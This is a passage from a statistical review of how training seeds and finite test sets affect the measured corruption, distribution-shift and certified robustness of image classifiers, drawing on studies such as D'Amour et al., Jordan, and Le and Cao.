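| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images was about 20 times the spread on clean ones. For BiT, contrast had the largest spread, so a corruption that produces a large spread across runs of one recipe may not do so for another.

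D'Amour and colleagues then correlated the scores across seeds. Clean accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy under each corruption, as did accuracies under different corruptions with one another, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. A Fisher interval includes zero whenever the observed correlation lies between −0.28 and 0.28 with 50 runs, or between −0.36 and 0.36 with 30. The results are therefore good evidence against a strong relationship but not against a moderate one, since an observed correlation of 0.2 over 50 runs has an interval of −0.08 to 0.45.

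Noise in the scores cannot explain the weak correlation between, for example, the pixelation and contrast scores of ResNet-50. If the networks' errors on different images are independent, the noise from using 50,000 test images has a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points for pixelation and 0.13 points for contrast. The observed spreads are 2.4 and 0.8 points, so about 97% or more of the variance in each score reflects true differences between the networks. Noise this small would barely weaken the correlation. Seeds that made a ResNet-50 better at classifying pixelated images apparently did little for its performance on low-contrast ones.

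The differences on ObjectNet are smaller, and D'Amour and colleagues checked whether chance could have produced them by comparing the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the networks. The observed spread was clearly larger on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50, and below 0.001 for BiT), but not on the ordinary ImageNet test set (p = 0.203 and 0.474). Two ResNet-50s also disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of the ImageNet images.

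This kind of check is especially important for small test sets. The same paper describes retraining a skin-condition classifier ten times. Across these runs, accuracy varied more within some skin types than over all patients. Small groups of photographs give noisier scores whatever the skin type, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the photographs and measured the spread again. Shuffling often gave a spread as large as the observed one for skin type II (437 photographs, p = 0.29), but rarely for type IV (798 photographs, p = 0.03). Since they tested four skin types, one p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence, and they present these results as exploratory.

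### Lucky seeds

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) measured only clean accuracy. Picard fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.11 percentage points. The best and worst seeds for each network differed by 0.37 to 0.46 points, and Picard notes that computer-vision researchers widely treat half a point on ImageNet as a significant improvement. He thought his design understated the spread, because all runs of a network began with the same weights except in the last layer. But the ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained from scratch had a standard deviation of 0.11 points, so starting from the same weights seems to have little effect on the spread in clean accuracy.

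Picard also trained a small network with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. This gap of 1.8 points mainly reflects the number of seeds. The largest and smallest of 10,000 normally distributed values are on average about 7.7 standard deviations apart, which here is 1.8 points. For 50 values, the average gap is 4.5 standard deviations, or about 0.45 points on ImageNet. The extremes Picard found are therefore roughly what a normal distribution would produce.

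His data cannot establish his conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because he scored each network on only one set of test images. A network may have a high score because it is better, or because it happened to classify more of those particular images correctly.

### How a finite test set makes equal networks look unequal

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that for standard training the second explanation is almost entirely correct. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a test set has 10,000 images. Of these, 9,000 are each classified correctly by every network or by none, and each network has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the other 1,000. All the networks are equally good, yet the number of correct answers among the 1,000 uncertain images has a standard deviation of √(1,000 ×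 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. Accuracy therefore has a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points across networks, about the same as in real CIFAR-10 training.

Jordan tested this idea with 60,000 training runs of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, each lasting 64 passes through the training data, and another 60,000 runs at each of several shorter durations.

1. **Split the test set.** He divided the 10,000 test images into two halves and scored every network on both. If some networks are truly better, those that do well on one half should also do well on the other. After 64 passes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated. The best quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the very best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.
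2. **Check whether errors on different images are independent.** One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the errors are independent, 36.2% × 60.7% = 21.97% of the networks should get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.
3. **Subtract the noise.** If image i has an error rate of εᵢ across networks, independent errors give test accuracy a variance of (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), where n is the number of images. Any further variance comes from networks that are better or worse in general.

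The formula for the true variance between networks is:

true variance = n/(n − 1) × [variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

For CIFAR-10, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, compared with the 0.145 expected if errors were independent. The difference between the squares is about 0.0012, which has a square root of 0.034. Jordan reports 0.033 from the unrounded figures. In the terms of the five-run example, the reliability of clean accuracy across seeds is (0.033 ÷ 0.149)², or about 5%.

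All the networks are tested on the same images, as in a crossed design. The usual formula for the standard deviation of a proportion does not account for this and gives 0.23 points for these networks, which overstates the noise between seeds.

Jordan's result contradicts intrinsically lucky seeds for his own training recipe, but not for every recipe. After four passes through the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, whereas independent errors alone would produce 0.22. The estimated true standard deviation was 0.52, so these networks differed in true quality. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can have a similar effect that is easy to miss. When Jordan doubled it from its best value, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance increased fivefold.

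### Seeds differ more when the test images are unfamiliar

Jordan then trained the network ResNet-18 on ImageNet 1,000 times and applied the same subtraction to five test sets.

| Test set | Contents | Estimated true standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
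| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Many drawings and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 |

The true spread on sketches was more than seven times the spread on ordinary photographs. These figures exclude test-set noise, so smaller test sets do not explain the pattern. Jordan connects it with a theory derived for a much simpler statistical model. In that theory, the training data do not determine how a model should treat inputs unlike any in the training set, so its random starting weights have more influence. He still considers the cause an open question.

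These results support the main claim of D'Amour and colleagues that training runs can be equivalent on ordinary images and still differ elsewhere. They also change how to interpret one of the correlations in that study. On the ImageNet validation set, the accuracy of Jordan's networks had an observed standard deviation of 0.118 points and a true one of 0.034, so the reliability of clean accuracy is (0.034 ÷ 0.118)² = 0.08. Even if true clean accuracy and true corruption accuracy were perfectly correlated across seeds, attenuation would reduce the expected correlation to about √0.08 = 0.29. A weak correlation with clean accuracy is therefore almost unavoidable within one recipe and is little evidence of how the two accuracies are related. However, because ImageNet-C contains corrupted versions of the same photographs, shared errors could raise the correlation.

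The correlations between the unfamiliar test sets are more informative. Of the ten pairs, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch had the strongest correlation, at 0.37 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.43, R² = 0.14). Jordan suggests that this is because both contain many sketch-like pictures. The other nine pairs all had correlations below 0.1 in magnitude, and R² for ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet was 0.001. Three of the nine correlations were statistically significant, but with 1,000 runs even a correlation of 0.07 is significant.

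Jordan did not correct these correlations for the remaining noise, so some of the true correlations may be larger. Still, they show no sign that some networks trained with the same recipe have a strong general robustness that raises their scores on every kind of unfamiliar image.

### When a few trainings fail

A standard deviation can hide the fact that a training recipe usually works but occasionally fails. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, trained a small network to recognise which of four regions of the body a CT image shows. CT images become noisier as the radiation dose falls, so they scanned a life-size dummy 150 times at one position in each region, using their scanner's lowest dose setting, and counted how often noise changed the network's answer. For their main model, this happened in 57.3% of the chest scans, 28.7% of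 the leg and foot scans, 18% of the brain and neck scans, and none of the abdomen and pelvis scans.

They then trained the network 100 times with the same data and settings. At the low dose, 14 of the 100 networks had robustness problems of varying severity. The 95% interval for this training setup's failure rate is about 9% to 22%. If the true rate is 14%, a laboratory that trains one network has an 86% chance of seeing no problem, and a laboratory that trains five has a 47% chance (0.86⁵).

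Testing the same networks on more scans would not reduce this risk. The 600 low-dose scans measure the effect of scanner noise precisely, but they contain only four views of one dummy, so they also tell us little about how the failure rate would vary between patients.

Repeating only the evaluation can make scores look more stable than they are. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for networks that resist adversarial attacks, the trained networks that were checked had standard deviations of at most 0.016 percentage points across repeated evaluations. This suggests that the attack procedure gives nearly the same score each time it is run on the same trained network, but it doesn't show how much the score would change if the network were retrained.

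### Eight seeds, worked through

Few papers use 50 or 1,000 training runs. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training method for robustness to corruptions, is more typical. Early in training, the method keeps the half of the filters in the first part of the network whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the other half with rearranged copies of them.

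They trained a ResNet-18 with this method eight times to check that the benefit did not depend on a lucky seed. They tested each network on clean ImageNet, on ImageNet-C, and on ImageNetV2-C, which they made by applying the same 15 corruption types to the ImageNet-V2 photographs. The table lists the networks from highest to lowest ImageNet-C score.

| Seed | Clean ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNetV2-C (%) |
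|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68.5 | 37.6 | 28.9 |
| 7 | 68.2 | 35.8 | 27.0 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 35.4 | 26.6 |
| 4 | 68.5 | 35.3 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 68.4 | 35.1 | 26.5 |
| 6 | 68.2 | 35.0 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 34.9 | 26.3 |
| 1 | 68.5 | 34.2 | 25.8 |
| Mean | 68.35 | 35.41 | 26.76 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Yang and colleagues describe the variance as minimal for both clean and corrupted accuracy. That is fair for clean accuracy, but the standard deviation on ImageNet-C is seven times as large. All eight networks did better on ImageNet-C than the ordinary ResNet-18, by an average of 2.5 points, but the table gives only one score for the ordinary network, 32.9%. If its accuracy varied as much from seed to seed as theirs did, the average difference would be only just significant at the 5% level.

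The paper does not correlate the columns, but the table contains everything needed to do so. The brackets contain 95% Fisher intervals.

| Pair of tests | All eight seeds | Without seed 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet and ImageNet-C | 0.20 (−0.59 to 0.79) | −0.44 (−0.90 to 0.47) |
| ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2-C | 0.99 (0.96 to 0.999) | 0.99 (0.96 to 0.999) |

The table does not establish a relationship between accuracy and robustness in either direction, because both intervals include zero by a wide margin. More accurate networks are slightly more robust in the first correlation, but less robust once one network is removed.

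A correlation depends on how much the models differ as well as on how closely the two scores are related, and the eight clean accuracies span only 0.3 points. The same paper also lists 14 convolutional networks with ordinary training, whose clean accuracies range from 55.6% (AlexNet) to 79.1% (ResNeXt-101). Across these networks, clean accuracy and mean corruption error on ImageNet-C correlate at −0.97, so the more accurate networks tend to make fewer errors on corrupted images.

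If one looks at a narrower range of clean accuracies, and the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same, the size of the correlation falls from r to:

ur ÷ √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here u is the standard deviation of clean accuracy across the eight seeds divided by that across the 14 networks. These are 0.14 and 8.4 points, so u is 0.017. With r = 0.97, the formula gives a correlation of 0.07 across seeds. The scatter between seeds is probably smaller than the scatter between architectures, which would make the correlation somewhat higher, and the slope within a recipe may also be different. But a relationship that is obvious across architectures can be almost undetectable across seeds, even if it is equally real in both.

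Test-set noise makes the problem worse. Jordan's networks were also ResNet-18s, with a similar spread in clean accuracy, so probably less than a tenth of the variance in the first column reflects true differences. That would limit the expected correlation to about 0.29, and a study would need roughly 90 seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

Yang and colleagues round accuracies to one decimal place, which is normal. But the eight clean scores span such a narrow range that they take only four values, with three networks sharing the lowest and three the highest. Each true score could be up to 0.05 points above or below the printed one. Such rounding errors typically change the correlation with ImageNet-C by about 0.08. At the extremes, the unrounded clean scores could give any correlation from about −0.06 to 0.46. Rounding has little effect on the other correlation,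 because the scores on both corrupted test sets cover about three points. Reporting more decimal places, or the number of correct answers for each network, would remove this source of error.

Seed 8 scored 37.6% on ImageNet-C, five standard deviations above the mean of the other seven. The numerator of the correlation coefficient between clean and ImageNet-C scores is a sum with one term for each network, and it equals 0.195. Seed 8's term is 0.328 and the other seven add up to −0.133, so the sum is positive only because of seed 8's term.

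A simple check is to recalculate the correlation between clean accuracy and ImageNet-C accuracy with each network left out in turn. The correlation is 0.52 without seed 1, −0.44 without seed 8, and between 0.12 and 0.30 when any other network is left out. Rank correlation limits the influence of extreme scores, but it still changes from 0.10 to −0.19 when seed 8 is left out.

None of this justifies deleting seed 8. It also had by far the best score on ImageNetV2-C, which uses different photographs, so its result on ImageNet-C was not due to a lucky choice of test images. Perhaps this recipe occasionally produces a much more robust network, or something else about that run was unusual, but eight seeds are too few to tell. A paper reporting the correlation should give it with and without this network. Training more seeds would show whether such results recur.

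The correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2-C stays above 0.99 whichever network is left out. Its confidence interval is narrow despite the small sample because Fisher intervals become much narrower as a correlation approaches 1. Seeds 1 to 7 alone span 1.6 points on ImageNet-C, and their order on ImageNetV2-C is almost exactly the same.

The two tests apply the same corruption types to different photographs, much as Jordan's two halves of CIFAR-10 contained different images from the same source. Jordan found almost no agreement between the halves because his fully trained networks hardly differed in true clean accuracy. The close agreement in Yang and colleagues' table indicates that their networks do differ in how well they handle these corruptions, and that the differences carry over to new photographs. This is evidence that the corruption score is reliable across seeds, but not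 that one kind of robustness correlates with another, because both columns average over the same 15 corruptions. D'Amour and colleagues found weak correlations when they compared different corruptions across the seeds of one recipe.

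## Certified robustness across ten random seeds

ImageNet-C tests a network on one damaged copy of each photograph for each corruption and severity. Certified robustness is a stronger property because it requires a proof that no input within a stated distance of the original changes the network's answer. Like corruption scores, certified scores can differ widely between networks trained with the same recipe. A recent study measured how much they varied over ten seeds and checked whether the best seeds also scored higher than the others on other inputs.

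### How a certificate works

Let f(x) be the class that a network assigns to an image x, and let ε (epsilon) be the largest change allowed to any pixel. The network is certifiably robust at x if a proof exists that:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε

This condition requires only that the answer stay the same, so a network can be robust at an image it misclassifies.

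Nobody can test every image x′, so a program called a verifier calculates limits on the network's outputs. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a range of values through the network. Suppose two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.3, ε is 0.1, and a neuron computes twice the first pixel minus the second. The first pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4, so the neuron's output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The verifier repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lower limit on the predicted class's score is above the upper limit on every other class's score, the verifier has proved that the network predicts the same class for every x′.

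The ranges are usually wider than necessary because IBP ignores that neurons in the same layer depend on the same pixels. A failed proof therefore does not mean that an attack exists. More precise verifiers calculate tighter limits and split difficult problems into cases, which takes longer.

A certified score thus depends on the verifier as well as the network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) gives the extreme example of a network trained to have tight IBP bounds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. IBP certified it on 74% of the test images, but another method, CROWN, certified it on only 3.7%.

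### Ten seeds on two datasets

In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) trained a small network, ResNet4, ten times on MNIST and ten times on Mars Frost, changing only the seed. Mars Frost is a NASA dataset of Martian surface images, which the network classifies by whether they show frost. Training used an ordinary loss function with no reward for robustness and stopped as soon as test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on Mars Frost.

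They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won an international competition every year from 2021 to 2025, for up to five minutes on each of the first 100 test inputs. A network's certified robustness is the percentage of these inputs for which the verifier completed a proof.

| Test | Mean over ten seeds (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 99.468 | 0.057 |
| MNIST, certified at ε = 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
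| MNIST, certified at ε = 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST, certified at ε = 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars Frost, accuracy | 84.335 | 0.198 |
| Mars Frost, certified at ε = 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars Frost, certified at ε = 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 |
| Mars Frost, certified at ε = 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars Frost, certified at ε = 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 |
| Mars Frost, certified at ε = 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 |
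| Mars Frost, certified at ε = 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

On MNIST, certified robustness varied about 500 times as much as accuracy. The design exaggerates this contrast, because stopping training at a fixed accuracy keeps the accuracies close together. Certified robustness is also more subject to chance, because it was measured on 100 images and accuracy on the full test set of 10,000. But chance in 100 yes-or-no results produces a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so most of the 28.9-point variation in certified robustness must reflect real differences between the networks.

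The stopping rule may have contributed to those differences. Some seeds reach 99.4% sooner than others, so the seed also determines how long training lasts. Jordan's briefly trained networks differed much more in quality than his fully trained ones. Correlating each network's number of training passes with its certified score would show whether training length matters here. The rule also keeps accuracy nearly constant across networks, so the study can't show whether more accurate networks are more robust.

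On MNIST, the spread is largest at ε = 0.007, where the mean is closest to 50%. Scores near 0 or 100% leave networks little room to differ, as the section on severity levels explains. Le and Cao also pruned each trained network by setting the smallest 10% to 80% of its convolutional weights to zero, then retrained it to the same accuracy threshold. In seven of the eight pruned groups, the spread was again largest at the ε whose mean was closest to 50%. These groups are weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because they all come from the same ten networks.

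Mars Frost does not fit, because its standard deviation is 6.0 points at a mean of 48.4% but 11.8 points at 39.1%. One unusual network could be responsible. If nine networks had a standard deviation of 6 points and the tenth scored 33 points below their average, the overall standard deviation would be about 11.8. Checking this would require the individual scores, not just their mean and standard deviation.

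### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

A split-half correlation estimates reliability without a second test. Le and Cao calculated each network's certified robustness separately on the first 50 inputs and the last 50, then correlated the ten pairs of scores, much as Jordan did with the two halves of CIFAR-10.

Each half has only 50 inputs, so it is a noisier measure than the full test. Let B be the between-run variance, as before, and let V be the variance of the noise in a half-test score. The expected correlation between the halves is r = B ÷ (B + V). Doubling the number of inputs halves the noise variance, so the reliability of the full score is:

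B ÷ (B + V/2) = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

The Spearman–Brown correction, 2r ÷ (1 + r), gives 0.622 ÷ 1.311 = 0.47 for r = 0.311. The table adds the corrected value and a 95% Fisher interval to each correlation that Le and Cao report.

| Dataset and ε | Correlation between halves | 95% interval (n = 10) | Estimated reliability of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 0.989 | 0.95 to 0.997 | 0.99 |
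| MNIST, 0.007 | 0.986 | 0.94 to 0.997 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 0.966 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0003 | 0.834 | 0.43 to 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0005 | 0.416 | −0.29 to 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0006 | 0.311 | −0.40 to 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0007 | 0.455 | −0.24 to 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0008 | 0.576 | −0.08 to 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0009 | 0.733 | 0.19 to 0.93 | 0.85 |

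Le and Cao conclude that lucky seeds generalise very well on MNIST and much worse on Mars Frost. The MNIST result is convincing even with ten networks, since none of its intervals starts below 0.86. The Mars Frost result is much less certain, because at ε = 0.0006 the results from ten networks are compatible with either no relationship between the halves or a strong one.

The correlations could also be weak because the ten Mars Frost networks are nearly equal in certified robustness. Each network's true robustness might be the same on any set of Martian images, but fifty inputs would be too few to measure the small differences between networks. The halves would then correlate weakly even though certified robustness generalised from one set of images to another.

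A simple check is to compare the observed spread with the spread that chance would produce. If a network has the same probability p of passing on each of 100 inputs, and the results are independent, the number of passes has a standard deviation of √[100 × p × (1 − p)]. The four middle Mars Frost sizes give:

| ε | Observed standard deviation | Binomial standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
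| 0.0006 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.0007 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.0008 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

With ten networks, none of these observed values is significantly above the binomial one. At ε = 0.0006, subtracting the binomial variance from the observed variance leaves 34.8 − 23.5 = 11.3, or a true standard deviation of about 3.4 points. With differences of that size, the expected correlation between the halves is only 0.19, below the observed 0.31. Low reliability is therefore enough to explain the weak correlation.

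By the same subtraction, real differences between networks account for 97% of the variance on MNIST at ε = 0.007. The two datasets may therefore have different split-half correlations simply because the MNIST networks differ more from one another.

The binomial formula probably overstates the noise, because all the networks were tested on the same inputs, as Jordan's were. If 40 of the 100 inputs passed for every network, 20 passed for none, and each of the other 40 had an even chance of passing for each network, the formula would give a standard deviation of 4.9 points, but the actual figure would be √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.2 points.

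The split-half correlations support the same conclusion. At the four middle sizes, the Spearman–Brown estimates imply noise of 3.1 to 4.3 points, less than the binomial values. The corresponding reliability is 0.47 to 0.73, compared with 0.09 to 0.38 from the binomial subtraction. Some of the differences between the Mars Frost networks therefore appear to be real, but ten networks are too few to establish how much of the variation is real. For example, at ε = 0.0006, converting the limits of the Fisher interval gives a reliability anywhere from zero to 0.88.

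The binomial figure is an upper limit on the noise only if a network's results on different images are otherwise independent. For example, if neighbouring images in the file showed the same stretch of ground, a network might pass or fail on several of them together, and the noise could exceed the binomial figure.

Le and Cao's warning against verifying several seeds and keeping the best one holds under either explanation. With a reliability of 0.47, a network that scores 10 points above average on these 100 inputs should score only about 4.7 points above average on new ones.

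If the problem is low reliability, testing more inputs will help. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r] for a test k times as long as one half, where r is the correlation between the halves. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 at ε = 0.0006 would take about 1,000 inputs per network. Each input takes up to five minutes to verify, so ten networks would need up to 833 hours for that perturbation size alone.

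More inputs would not help in the same way if the first 50 images differed in kind from the last 50 and the networks ranked differently on each kind. Researchers could test for this by repeatedly splitting the 100 inputs into random halves. If those halves correlated more strongly than the first and last 50 did, the order of the images would matter.

The Kuder–Richardson formula, which dates from 1937, avoids choosing a split altogether:

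reliability = n ÷ (n − 1) × [1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ S²]

Here n is the number of inputs, pᵢ is the share of networks that pass on input i, and S² is the variance of the number of passes across networks. The formula expresses Jordan's noise subtraction as a share of the observed variance. It requires the result for each input, so studies of this kind should publish those results as well as the totals.

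### Is the spread larger than published gains?

Le and Cao also compared their standard deviations with the gains in certified robustness that eleven papers report for new methods. The two largest gains were 9.85 and 8.5 points. To test whether the true standard deviation across seeds exceeds a gain g, they used a chi-square test, whose statistic for n networks with an observed standard deviation s is:

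(n − 1) × s² ÷ g²

For MNIST, with s = 28.9 and g = 9.85, the test statistic is about 77 and the p-value is 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. For Mars Frost, with s = 11.8, the p-value is 0.171 against the largest gain and 0.0456 against the second largest. The paper concludes that many published gains are unconvincing because they are probably no larger than the spread between seeds.

The MNIST result is clear for these networks, but the Mars Frost result is fragile. The standard deviation of 11.8 points is the largest of six, and the other five, from 4.9 to 6.3 points, are smaller than both gains. Multiplying the p-value of 0.0456 by six, a standard correction for choosing among six tests, gives 0.27.

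A larger problem is that the standard deviation of single runs is the wrong measure for judging a gain, which is a difference between two methods. If each method has n independent runs with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference between their means is s × √(2/n). With s = 11.8, this is 16.7 points for one run per method and 5.3 points for ten. Comparing a gain with s is therefore too lenient for papers that train each network once and too strict for papers that average many runs.

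In Le and Cao's pruning results, networks with 40% of their weights pruned had the highest average on MNIST at ε = 0.007, 59.7% against 54.3% for the unpruned ones. The standard error of this difference is about 12.5 points if the two groups are independent, so a gap of 5.4 points is no evidence that light pruning helps. Pruning 80% of the weights lowered the average to 16.6%, a loss of 37.7 points. That loss is 3.7 standard errors, even though it is not much larger than the standard deviation of single runs. Comparing each pruned network with the unpruned one it came from might be more precise.

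The published gains also come from networks unlike Le and Cao's ResNet4. Papers on certified robustness often use certified training, which trains a network so that a verifier can bound its outputs tightly. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, uses a seven-layer convolutional network that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) calls the de facto standard for evaluating such methods. ResNet4 had a different architecture and did not undergo certified training.

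Certified training seems to produce much more consistent scores. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* repeated IBP training with ten seeds, and *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) trained each of ten small networks five times with a related method, CROWN-IBP. The table compares their results on MNIST.

| Source | Training | Runs per setting | ε | Standard deviation of certified score (points) |
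|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and Cao | Ordinary | 10 | 0.006 to 0.008 | 20.5 to 28.9 |
| *On the Paradox of Certified Training* | IBP | 10 | 0.3 | 0.56 and 2.45 |
| *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* | CROWN-IBP | 5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.008 to 0.9 |
| *CTBENCH* | Six certified methods | 3 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.03 to 0.21 |

Scores close to 100% do not fully explain the low spreads. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, one of the IBP networks had a mean certified robustness of 51.3%, which leaves room for a large spread, but its standard deviation over ten seeds was only 0.86 points.

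Le and Cao are right that uncertainty estimates are rare in this field, but wrong that none of the eleven papers gives any. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training*, one of the eleven, reports standard deviations in an appendix, but only for its small networks, so the uncertainty of its main results is unknown. For example, its largest MNIST network had a verified error of 7.02% with CROWN-IBP and 8.47% with IBP at ε = 0.3, though the two versions also differed in training length, batch size and learning rate. This gain of 1.45 points would be 1.7 standard errors if both versions varied as much as the most variable small network at that ε, and about seven if they varied as much as the median one.

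Choosing the best seed can also inflate a published score. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* tuned its training settings on one seed, and its main MNIST results, 74.0% and 86.8%, turned out to be the best of the ten seeds for each network. The averages were 70.7% and 86.1%. The paper discloses this and notes that an uncertainty of two standard deviations in its IBP results would not change its conclusions. Repeating the other training methods with more seeds was not feasible.

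Reported standard deviations can be too imprecise to show whether a gain is real. *CTBENCH* describes most of its improvements over earlier results as larger than three standard deviations, and this holds for 10 of its 18 comparisons on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. But each standard deviation comes from only three seeds. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to six times it. For IBP on CIFAR-10, the reported standard deviation is 0.68 points, so the interval runs from 0.35 to 4.3 points and includes the 2.5-point improvement.

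## Grouping image corruptions from the scores of 21 models

Over three studies, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici developed a claim about the structure of robustness. They trained networks on one corruption and tested them on others, used the results to score how much two corruptions overlap, and sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by that score. They then checked the categories on 21 other models. Their work covers many kinds of training, but they don't report retraining any model with a new seed.

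### Training on one corruption and testing on another

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They trained one network only on ordinary images, and each of the others on ordinary images plus images with one kind of noise or blur. The tables give the accuracy ratios, with one column per network.

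| Tested on | Trained on ordinary images only | Trained with Gaussian noise | Trained with salt-and-pepper noise | Trained with speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Speckle noise | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

| Tested on | Trained on ordinary images only | Trained with defocus blur | Trained with zoom blur | Trained with glass blur | Trained with motion blur |
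|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Zoom blur | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Glass blur | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Motion blur | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Every network trained on one noise improved on the other two, and every network trained on one blur improved on the other three. Each column comes from a single training run, but random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the pattern. The smallest of these 18 improvements is 0.10, whereas pixelation had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between seeds among the ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues retrained, which would be about 0.03 on this scale. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the noise-trained networks are too small to interpret.

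The researchers concluded that the noises overlap with one another, as do the blurs. To avoid counting the same kind of robustness several times, they kept only Gaussian noise and defocus blur from these groups. Their benchmark also includes eight other perturbations.

### The claim that adversarial robustness is independent

Laugros and colleagues then trained one network on all ten perturbations, and four networks on adversarial examples from four attacks. The network trained on the perturbations had a mean ratio of 0.97 over the ten, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary network, but its scores under attack were within 0.02 of the ordinary network's. The four adversarially trained networks resisted attacks much better, but their mean ratios were 0.84 or 0.85. The researchers concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent.

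Fairly good evidence suggests that training on common perturbations did not help against attacks. When the attacker had to compute the attack on a different network, the ordinary network's ratios were between 0.68 and 0.95. Most of these ratios left ample room for improvement, but the training did not improve them.

Adversarial training, however, changed the scores for individual perturbations considerably:

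| Perturbation | Ordinary network | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Electrical interference | 0.81 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.85 |

The other three perturbations changed by at most 0.03. For the network trained on PGD, an attack computed in several small steps, the gains add up to 0.38 and the losses to 0.34, so the mean rose by 0.004. On a benchmark with three noises and four blurs, like ImageNet-C, the mean gain would have been about 0.05 if the extra noises and blurs had improved as much as the ones in the table.

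Across the ordinary network and the four adversarially trained ones, the ratios for noise and contrast correlate at −0.997. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between the ordinary network and the other four, but among those four it is still −0.97. Five networks are too few to give a precise figure, but these results look like a trade-off between noise and contrast rather than independence.

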